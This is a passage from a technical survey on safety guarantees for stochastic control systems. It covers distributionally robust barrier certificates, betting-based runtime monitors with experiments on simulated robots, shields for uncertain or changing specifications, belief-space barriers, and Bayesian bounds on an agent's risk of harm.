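For bounded noise, they enlarge the set of possible disturbances instead. In a linear system, the region that the state never leaves grows in the same proportion. (The paper's formula inverts the scaling factor.) If the car steers by $u=-x/4$ and gusts never exceed 0.5 metres, it stays within 0.67 metres of the centre. Gusts that are 10% stronger extend this to 0.73 metres, still inside the lane. Without steering, the region already fills the lane, so stronger gusts could push the car out.

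The mean and covariance do not determine the shape of a distribution. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) models an opponent who picks the noise distribution from an ambiguity set at each step, without revealing the choice to the controller. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this set by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

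With distances measured as a root mean square, the ambiguity set of radius 0.1 around the car's original noise contains the normal distribution with standard deviation 0.35. It also contains a distribution that moves about 5% of the gusts to just over a metre. From the centre, the car's risk in one step is about 5% under this distribution, compared with 0.4% under the wider normal distribution and 0.006% under the original one. Protecting against all the distributions in the set requires more caution than protecting only against a wrong standard deviation.

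The set contains infinitely many distributions, but a short argument bounds the worst of them. Let the estimated distribution consist of $M$ equally likely samples $\hat w_i$, and let $\theta$ be the radius. For a distance of order $p$, every distribution $\mu$ in the set and every $\lambda\ge0$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\mu[B(x')]\le\lambda\theta^p+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\max_w\Big\{B\big(f(x,u,w)\big)-\lambda\,|w-\hat w_i|^p\Big\}.$$

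The opponent may move each sample $\hat w_i$ to any point $w$, with a penalty of $\lambda|w-\hat w_i|^p$. The average of $|w-\hat w_i|^p$ is at most $\theta^p$, so adding back $\lambda\theta^p$ covers the average penalty. For polynomial systems, a sum-of-squares search can then find the barrier and the policy.

In one test, a heater had to bring a room into a narrow temperature range within 12 steps, with probability at least 0.9. Chen and colleagues solved this with dynamic programming, without a barrier. They repeated each design 100 times with new noise samples and compared it with a design that treated the samples as the true distribution.

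| Noise samples | Radius | Robust designs that met the requirement | Non-robust designs that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Robustness had no drawback in this task, because every successful robust design achieved the highest possible probability. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the guarantee applies only if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, and here it often didn't. The empirical distribution of forty noise samples is on average about 0.012 away from the true distribution, more than twice the ambiguity set's radius.

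A second test used a barrier with a guaranteed safety probability of 0.9 over 40 steps. In 10,000 simulated runs, the system stayed safe 99.3% of the time with a radius of 0.1 and 91.8% with a radius of 0.01. The estimate of the noise distribution came from five samples, and the noise ranges over an interval five units long. No distribution on five points comes within 0.2 of the true distribution, so the true distribution lay outside both sets. The experiments are good evidence that planning for nearby distributions protects against sampling errors, but they do not test the guarantee itself.

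*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a radius. It assumes known dynamics and independent noise from one unknown distribution, and builds a barrier from noise samples with a PAC guarantee. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the permitted chance of a wrong inference, whereas an earlier method needed a number proportional to $1/\beta$. Using samples removes the risk of assuming the wrong shape for the distribution, but it does not help if the wind changes after the developers have collected them.

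### Betting against a certificate

A robust certificate covers only the errors that its designers anticipated. Cao and colleagues instead test the certificate during operation, without a model of the dynamics. Their hypothesis is that the barrier never rises on average, as the theorem for an unlimited horizon requires. The monitor bets against this hypothesis:

1. Before each step, it chooses a betting fraction $\lambda_t\ge0$ using only past observations.
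2. After the step, it computes the barrier's increment $\delta_{t+1}=B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)$.
3. It multiplies its capital, which starts at 1, by $1+\lambda_t\delta_{t+1}$.
4. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$.

If the hypothesis is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the capital is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm by $\alpha$, however often the monitor checks.

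For $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm threshold is 20. If the barrier rises by 0.02 at every step and the betting fraction is 10, each step multiplies the capital by 1.2. The capital is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, which triggers the alarm.

A fraction of 10 is allowed only if the barrier cannot fall by more than 0.1 in one step, since the capital could otherwise become negative. When the dynamics are unknown, the only guarantee is that $B$ never falls below 0, so Cao and colleagues limit $\lambda_t$ to $1/B(x_t)$. This limit makes a steady climb harder to detect, because the capital cannot exceed $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$ while the barrier only rises. If the barrier climbs steadily from 0.1, the capital is at most 10 when $B$ reaches 1, the level that marks unsafe states.

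$B$ usually rises and falls along a real trajectory, and a monitor gains by betting mainly before the rises. Cao and colleagues set the fraction to bet to the sum of recent increments divided by the sum of their squares, subject to the limit, with older increments counting for less. They do not bet when the first sum is negative. Without the discount on older increments, the sum of increments would be $B(x_t)-B(x_0)$, and an early fall could hide a later rise.

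*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to ranking functions, reach-avoid supermartingales and other certificates that limit an expected change. One of its betting rules gives more weight to past observations from nearby states.

In the car example, with a standard deviation of 0.35, $x^4$ grows on average faster than the certificate allows within about 0.55 metres of the centre, but falls steeply near the edges. Over a long run inside the lane, its average increment is almost zero, below the permitted 0.0141. A monitor that treats all positions alike would therefore miss the violation, but one that bets only near the centre could detect it.

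### Alarms in practice

Cao and colleagues first tested their monitor on small systems with $\alpha=0.05$, simulating 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with valid certificates, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. For two systems with invalid certificates, it exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states. With a simpler monitor that always bets the maximum, it exceeded 5% from only 18% of the starting states in one of these systems and 24% in the other.

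They also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or place a wine bottle on a rack. Moving outside a box-shaped region around the workspace counted as unsafe. Some faults rotated the arm's commands, and some of these also suppressed small movements. Other faults pushed the hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

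| 180 runs with faults | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Left the box | 83 | 19 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 |

None of the 30 runs without faults raised an alarm. Evaluating the barrier and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1% of the time between two commands. To make the monitor react faster, Cao and colleagues lowered the threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the constant threshold, 40 runs left the box despite the stop.

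The stop prevents harm but does not repair the policy. When the recorded runs were used to correct the policy's commands, 101 of the 180 runs completed the task and only one left the box.

### What an alarm does not show

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but it does not mean that the run will become unsafe. In one of the small systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm, although none became unsafe. When a force of 10 newtons pushed the robot's hand, half of the 30 runs raised an alarm. None of them would have left the box, and stopping them reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10.

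The absence of an alarm does not prove safety either. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, which violated the certificate at every step, yet each of their three monitors detected the violation in fewer than half of the runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three monitors detected the violation in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. In a heating system, only the monitor that used location detected an 8% heating loss, after a median of 3,043 observations.

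They also proved a bound on the delay. Let the score be the barrier's excess growth divided by the largest possible loss in one step, and suppose that it is at most 1 and averages at least $\varepsilon$ at every step. With a suitable constant bet, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha\rho\gamma}$$

steps, where $\rho$ is the capital behind the bet at the start. For $\varepsilon=0.04$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\rho=1$, an even chance of detection takes up to about 18,000 steps. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this number.

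A monitor can only test the certificate in the states the system visits. In another of their examples, a robot starts ten metres from its target, and a ranking function fails only on a slope between seven and three metres from the target. The robot advances by half a centimetre per step on average, so it takes about 600 steps to reach the slope, and no monitor can find the violation before then.

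Some failures happen too fast for any such test to catch. In several of the robot arm's tasks, strong faults drove the arm out of the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

The car's developers could do better by testing the model directly. If they can measure the gusts and suspect a standard deviation of 0.35, they can divide the suspected normal density by the original one at each gust and multiply these ratios together. The product is also a valid bet against the original model, and it would reach 20 after about 21 steps on average. Even so, the car has roughly a one in five chance of leaving its lane within 21 steps. Direct tests can also raise alarms about model errors that do not affect safety, whereas a test of the certificate would not.

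### What each view can answer

A robust certificate proves that one policy is safe for every system in a set. It cannot prove that the real system belongs to that set, and neither can a shield or a finite model. With a finite model, though, it is easy to repeat the calculation with wider probability intervals and find how large an error makes the guarantee fail.

A shield protects against changes in the agent but not against changes in the real system. It does make faults easier to trace. If the model is correct, every permitted action satisfies the barrier condition, so an alarm that the condition has been violated points to the model or the shield rather than to what the agent has learned. A cautious agent can delay this alarm because it keeps the barrier function's growth well below the permitted limit, which hides some of the model's error.

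Results from test runs on the real machine account for every error in the model, even those nobody thought of. But a change in the wind can invalidate these results, just as it can invalidate a barrier function.

The experiments above are simulations in which the researchers chose the errors, so they cannot settle how useful a proof is in practice. Records from deployed machines could, by showing whether an ambiguity set based on one season's data still contains the next season's disturbances, and whether certified systems fail more often than their bounds allow. They would also show how long real faults take to cause harm, and therefore whether a monitor that needs hundreds of observations is fast enough. If disturbances regularly fall outside the sets, developers should treat a certificate as a hypothesis, monitor whether it holds, and give the system a safe way to stop. If they rarely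 do, robust certificates are worth using despite their looser bounds.

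## When the safety specification is uncertain

Even with a perfect model of the car and the wind, nobody can prove that the car stays in its lane without knowing where the lane is. This knowledge can be incomplete in four ways:

- The unsafe set has an unknown parameter. Snow covers the edge lines, and the lane is somewhere between 1.6 and 2 metres wide.
- The specification changes during operation. Roadworks shift the lane while the car is driving.
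- Perception is unreliable. The lane's position is certain, but a dirty camera misjudges where the car is.
- Several specifications are plausible. Two documents disagree about whether the hard shoulder belongs to the lane, and people can only say how likely each reading is.

In all four cases, one can list candidate specifications and look for a barrier function for each. The guarantee from the barrier theorem then depends on how one combines the barriers.

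### Several candidates under one policy

Suppose a delivery drone follows a fixed policy, and two maps differ on which field is closed to it. The north field is closed on the first map, and the south field is closed on the second. The operator's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.9 in the first map and 0.1 in the second. At the drone's starting point, the barrier value is 0.02 for the north field and 0.30 for the south field.

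Let $\theta$ stand for a candidate specification, $B_\theta$ for its barrier and $\kappa(\theta)$ for its credence. It helps to cap each barrier at 1:

$$C_\theta(x)=\min\{B_\theta(x),\,1\}.$$

A capped barrier cannot rise from an unsafe state, where it is already 1, so it is a supermartingale even without freezing the system.

Three bounds follow from the barrier theorem. Whichever map is right, the risk of entering the closed field is at most 0.30, the larger of the two values. The average risk, weighted by credence, is at most

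$$0.9\cdot0.02+0.1\cdot0.30=0.048.$$

The risk of entering at least one of the two fields is at most $0.02+0.30=0.32$. This bound follows from adding the capped barriers. Their sum never rises on average, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The sum is also at least 1 in each field, so Ville's inequality applies.

We cannot instead use the maximum of the barriers, 0.30, to bound the probability of entering either field, because the maximum of two supermartingales need not be a supermartingale. Suppose a gust is about to carry the drone over one of the fields, each with probability 1/2. Both barriers are 0.5 before the gust. Afterwards, one is 1 and the other is 0. Neither barrier rises on average, but their maximum always rises from 0.5 to 1. Treating the maximum as a barrier would therefore give a bound of 50% on the risk of entering a field, when the actual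 risk is 100%.

The sum becomes useless when there are many candidates. With 100 candidates and a barrier value of 0.02 for each, the sum is 2, but a probability is never more than 1. A single barrier for the union of all the unsafe sets may give a much tighter bound, because one flight path can cross several of them. If the candidates are nested, as when a lane may be 1.6 or 2 metres wide, a barrier for the narrowest lane covers them all.

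### Updating the credences

The operator may learn more during the flight. Suppose a radio warning goes out with probability 0.9 if the south field is closed and 0.1 if the north field is closed. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning raises the credence in the second map from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average of the barriers rises from 0.048 to 0.16. Hearing nothing lowers the credence to 0.012 and the average to about 0.023. The warning has a probability of 0.18, and $0.18\cdot0.16+0.82\cdot0.0234\approx0.048$, so the expected value of the average after the update equals its value before.

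This holds in general. Let $\kappa_t(\theta)$ be the credences at time $t$ and let

$$A_t=\sum_\theta\kappa_t(\theta)\,C_\theta(x_t).$$

$A_t$ is the expected value of the right candidate's barrier, given everything the operator has observed. Under Bayes' rule, the expected value of a quantity today equals the average of its possible expected values tomorrow. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[A_{t+1}\mid\text{past}]=\sum_\theta\kappa_t(\theta)\,\mathbb E[C_\theta(x_{t+1})\mid\text{past},\theta]\le A_t,$$

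so the updated average is again a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, for example, the probability that it ever reaches 0.48 is at most 10%.

The proof requires three conditions. First, each barrier's condition must hold under its own candidate, given all past evidence. If the policy depends on the evidence, the barrier's condition must hold for every action the policy might choose.

Second, the probabilities in Bayes' rule must account for how the evidence arose. A drone that switches off its receiver receives no warnings. If the operator treats this silence as evidence, the estimated risk drops from 0.048 to 0.023, whereas a correct update would leave it unchanged. With correct updates, an agent cannot lower its estimated risk on average just by choosing which evidence to collect.

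Third, "on average" means weighted by the operator's own credences. If the south field is in fact closed, the update raises the average of the barriers from 0.048 to about 0.15 in expectation. The guarantee covers the mixture of candidates, while an individual candidate has only its own bound of 0.30.

### Why a shield is harder

A shield for several candidate specifications could permit only the actions that all of them allow, but there may be no such action. For example, if the drone has to cross one of the two fields, the shield for the first map allows only the southern route and the shield for the second map allows only the northern one.

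Averaging does not solve this, because the average of two inductive upper bounds need not be inductive when each assumes the best action for its own candidate. If the drone knew which field was closed, it could always choose the other, so the least possible risk is 0 under each map, and the average of the two is also 0. But the drone has to choose without knowing, and its average risk is 0.1 on the southern route and 0.9 on the northern route.

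One remedy is to include the credences in the state and compute the least average risk, here 0.1, for the enlarged system. This adds a continuous variable for every candidate after the first. Another remedy is to start from one backup policy and find a barrier for it under every candidate. The backup action then always satisfies all the barrier conditions, so there is always an action that does. If the shield permits only such actions, the bounds for the backup policy hold for every policy run under the shield.

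### An unsafe set with unknown parameters

An unknown parameter is easiest to handle when it has proven bounds. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have an expert prove a shield safe for all values within such bounds. The shield allows more actions as observations tighten the bounds. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point although its braking power is uncertain.

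The same reasoning applies if the stopping point is uncertain. Suppose it lies between 900 and 1,000 metres from the start, and the train needs 200 metres to stop. The shield must treat 900 metres as the limit and start braking at 700 metres. If a measurement shows that the point is at least 960 metres from the start, the shield can wait until 760 metres to brake.

Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never turn a state considered safe into one considered unsafe. If the limit moved back from 960 to 900 metres after the train had travelled 740, the train could no longer stop in time. Their shields meet this requirement by only replacing a limit with a tighter one.

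Measurements are noisy, so each new limit can be wrong with some probability. In one system, an expert writes rules for computing limits from observations and must prove a statement that accompanies each rule. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and an agent can learn how to distribute the allowed probability of error across measurements. For example, it might reserve more of it for measurements that would let it drive faster. The method doesn't require a list of candidates, but it depends on the expert finding the proofs.

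### A specification that changes during operation

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles, and each discovery changes its safety specification. If each of 400 grid cells may hold an obstacle, there are $2^{400}$ possible specifications, far too many to compute a shield for each in advance. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step is slow.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute one shield for each cell before deployment, treating that cell as the only obstacle. During operation, their program selects the shields for the obstacles in view and keeps only the actions that all those shields allow.

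Some states may then have no action left, even though each shield alone would allow one. The program treats these states as unsafe and works backwards from them, like the algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues, until every remaining state has an allowed action. Corsi and colleagues proved that the result is the most permissive shield for the combined specification. It is the most permissive because any controller that is safe for the combined specification must also be safe for each part, so it can only use actions that remain after the first step. With a grid, this holds only for the finite model.

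The robot must also be ready for obstacles it has not yet seen. Corsi and colleagues surround the visible area with an artificial fence and treat everything beyond it as unsafe, so the robot may only take actions that leave it able to stay inside the visible area forever. As it moves, ground treated as unsafe may turn out to be free. The argument holds only if obstacles do not move and the robot never needs the strip of ground that drops out of view behind it. The second condition is plausible for a robot that can stop and reverse.

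In tests of the method on 70 random navigation problems, a simulated wheeled robot with bounded disturbances never hit an obstacle, though it sometimes got stuck. The preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 on the finest. Adapting the shield was up to five times as fast as recomputing it, but took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. The robot's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to wait for the shield to be updated.

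If the unsafe set changes according to known probabilities, it can be made part of the state. *Stochastic Hybrid System Controller Synthesis for Reachability Specifications Encoded by Random Sets* (2013) derives the policy with the highest probability of reaching a random target while avoiding a random unsafe set. *Control synthesis for stochastic systems given automata specifications defined by stochastic sets* extends the idea to sets that move at random and to specifications given by automata. The barrier theorem also applies to the enlarged system, but describing the moving sets adds dimensions, and the second paper uses an approximation to keep the computation manageable.

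### Uncertain perception

Sometimes the specification is clear but the agent cannot tell whether it is about to violate it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then turns this single estimate into a set of possible states. The network is first tested on images it was not trained on, and the sets are made large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state of the set.

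If perception is perfect and the shield permits only actions after which the least possible risk is at most $\lambda$, the risk over $n$ steps is provably at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. This assumes that the starting state is safe and that the shield always has an action it can permit. For $\lambda=0.1$, the bound is 41% over 5 steps and 96% over 30.

Scarbro and colleagues have no such theorem for imperfect perception. The 95% applies to images like those in the test, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it receives. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the procedure, and leave the proof to future work. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of sets. Even if each set contained the true state with probability 95%, independently of the others, at least one of 30 sets would miss it with probability 79%.

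In the experiment, a small simulated robot stood in for the aircraft. The model had 15 states and three actions, and a program computed the risks for up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally made leaving the taxiway less likely than a shield that used only the network's single estimate. With 95% sets, the aircraft rarely ran out of allowed actions and was more likely to complete its run. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it often had no allowed action left and completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield. Part of the reduction in failures therefore came from runs that ended early. Whether ending a run early is acceptable depends on what the aircraft does next, since stopping on a taxiway is much safer than stopping in the air.

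### Soft shields

*Probabilistic logic shields* do not block actions. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

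A short program of logical rules computes the safety probabilities from sensor readings. In the paper's example, a sensor reading gives a probability of 0.8 that an obstacle is ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1-0.8\cdot0.9=0.28$. Suppose the policy accelerates half the time and otherwise brakes, which is always safe. The shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%, and the risk of a crash in this step from 36% to 16%.

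Yang and colleagues proved that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original. If $S$ is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, that policy's safety is $\mathbb E[S]$ and the shielded policy's is $\mathbb E[S^2]/\mathbb E[S]$, which is at least as large because variance cannot be negative. But the theorem sets no upper limit on the risk. If every action is safe with probability 0.28, the shield leaves the policy unchanged. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the remaining unsafe actions as something agents can learn from, which may be reasonable in a simulator but not with the only prototype of a drone.

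In three simulated games with noisy sensors, violations during training were about 51% lower than without a shield and about 25% lower than with a shield that rounded each sensor reading to yes or no. In a racing game, the rounding shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because its rules did not account for the car's momentum.

Looking further ahead reduces violations, but the cost rises steeply. The table gives the figures for Pac-Man, with violations on a normalised scale.

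| Steps ahead | Size of the compiled program | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not tested |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning the safety of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of a manoeuvre here is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, and a neural network learns this value from experience. In a simulated city, an agent shielded by a network trained in advance committed almost no violations on the larger of two maps. When the network learned along with the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than it did without a shield, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method.

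These tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the results concern longer horizons more than uncertain specifications. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, which is wrong when the uncertainty is about one fixed fact. If a field is open with probability 0.9, a ten-step flight across it is allowed with probability 0.9, but the product is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. The shield would avoid the field far more than the uncertainty justifies.

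### Barriers for beliefs

An agent that cannot observe its state can track how probable each state is. These probabilities, together called its belief, take continuous values even if there are finitely many states. The standard model for such agents is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, look for a barrier that is a function of time and belief. It must be negative for all initial beliefs and positive, at a chosen time, for unacceptable beliefs, for example those that assign a probability of more than 10% to having fallen off a dune. It must also never increase from one step to the next, for any action, any sensor reading and any values of the uncertain probabilities within given intervals.

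This condition contains no expected value, so the maximum of two barriers is also a barrier. If neither function ever rises, the larger of the two cannot rise either. One can therefore find separate barriers for two requirements and combine them without adding up risks. However, the condition must hold even for the least likely sensor readings.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that uses an inaccurate sensor to tell a valuable rock from a worthless one. They searched for polynomial barriers and reported lower bounds on the probability of identifying both rocks correctly. After 10 steps, the bound was 0.12 with degree-1 polynomials and 0.57 with degree-3 polynomials, compared with a worst-case value of 0.61 from other programs. After 20 steps, the degree-3 bound was 0.73, and the value from the other programs was 0.84.

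The theorem requires these figures to hold for every sequence of sensor readings, but they cannot. A correctly updated belief about the rocks does not change on average, so at every step some possible reading fails to raise it. A run of such readings would leave the rover no more confident after 20 steps than at the start. The figures are probably averages over readings. The theorem is sound, but the example does not show how tight its bounds are. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case may be too conservative when people know how likely the different probabilities are.

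### Worst case or average

Once there are credences, someone has to decide what it means to satisfy an uncertain specification. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, discuss a robot that learns to set a table by watching a person who always puts down the dishes before the cutlery. The order may be a rule or a coincidence. They propose four criteria for choosing a plan:

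- satisfy the most likely specification,
- satisfy as many specifications as possible,
- maximise the total credence of the satisfied specifications,
- ignore the least likely specifications, up to a chosen total credence, and apply the previous criterion to the rest.

They recommend the second criterion when the specifications come from different experts and the third when a program has inferred them from demonstrations. The other two criteria require less computation. In the table example, the choice of criterion hardly matters because putting down the dishes first satisfies both readings of the specification.

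This matters a lot for the drone. Satisfying only the most likely specification means ignoring the south field, and so does ignoring specifications with a total credence of up to 0.1. The criteria of Shah and colleagues are rewards to maximise and do not bound the risk. Counting every ignored specification as a certain violation gives a bound of $0.1+0.9\cdot0.02=0.118$. The barrier for the south field reduces this bound to 0.048.

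One argument for using the worst case is that an average risk of 4.8% satisfies a 5% limit even though the risk may be 30% if the second map is right. The worst-case bound also needs no credences, which are often little more than guesses. The argument for using the average is that a worst-case rule gives an unreliable map the same weight as an official one, so one far-fetched candidate is enough to forbid every useful action.

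The choice between the average and the worst case depends partly on whether the runs share the same doubt. Suppose both barrier values equal the true risks, and 1,000 drones fly in 1,000 towns, each with its own pair of maps. If the credences are accurate, about 48 drones enter a closed field, so the average is a good guide. If instead one drone flies the same route 1,000 times, it enters the closed field about 20 times if the first map is right and about 300 times if the second is. The average of 48 is far from both outcomes, and an operator who could not accept 300 violations should use the worst case or find out which map is right before flying.

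*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to bound the probability of harm given several theories of the world, one of which is correct. The method multiplies each theory's credence by the probability of harm it predicts, chooses the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. This is a compromise between averaging the predictions, where the other theories can outweigh the correct one, and using the most pessimistic prediction, which gives too much weight to implausible theories.

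For the drone, the products are $0.9\cdot0.02=0.018$ and $0.1\cdot0.30=0.03$, so the rule chooses the second map and a bound of 0.30. If the credence in the second map were 0.05, the products would be 0.019 and 0.015. The rule would then choose the first map and a bound of 0.02, which is too low if the second map is right.

Their theorem states that such errors eventually stop. If the data are independent samples, there are at most countably many theories, and the correct one starts with a positive credence, then after some finite amount of data the bound never falls below the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give this amount, so a guardrail based on the bound could be wrong early on, when an agent has the least data.

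### When the true specification is missing

All these guarantees assume that the true specification is among the candidates. If the closed field is actually the west one, neither of the drone's barriers bounds the risk of entering it. Defenders of candidate sets can say that two maps cover more possibilities than one, and that a single written specification can also be wrong. Critics can answer that a list of candidates and credences looks more complete than it is.

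One way to acknowledge the gap is to reserve some credence for "something else" and count it as a certain violation. With 1% reserved, the drone's average bound rises from 0.048 to about 0.058. No data determine the 1%, but stating it lets others dispute it. A worst-case rule that included "something else" would forbid every flight. The fence of Corsi and colleagues avoids this because it treats only unseen ground as unsafe and the robot can stay where it is.

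More data may not help, and can even hide the problem. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the credences can concentrate on the theories that fit the data best. These theories need not be accurate about harm. Suppose the drone hears a warning on 6 of 20 flights, where the first map predicts about 2 and the second about 18. Treating the flights as independent, Bayes' rule reduces the credence in the second map from 0.1 to less than three in a billion. The operator is now almost certain of the first map, although that map gives six or more warnings a probability of only about 1%. Checking each map's predictions separately would reveal the poor fit. That would be a good reason to keep the drone on the ground until someone finds out whether the west field is closed, which the check alone would not show.
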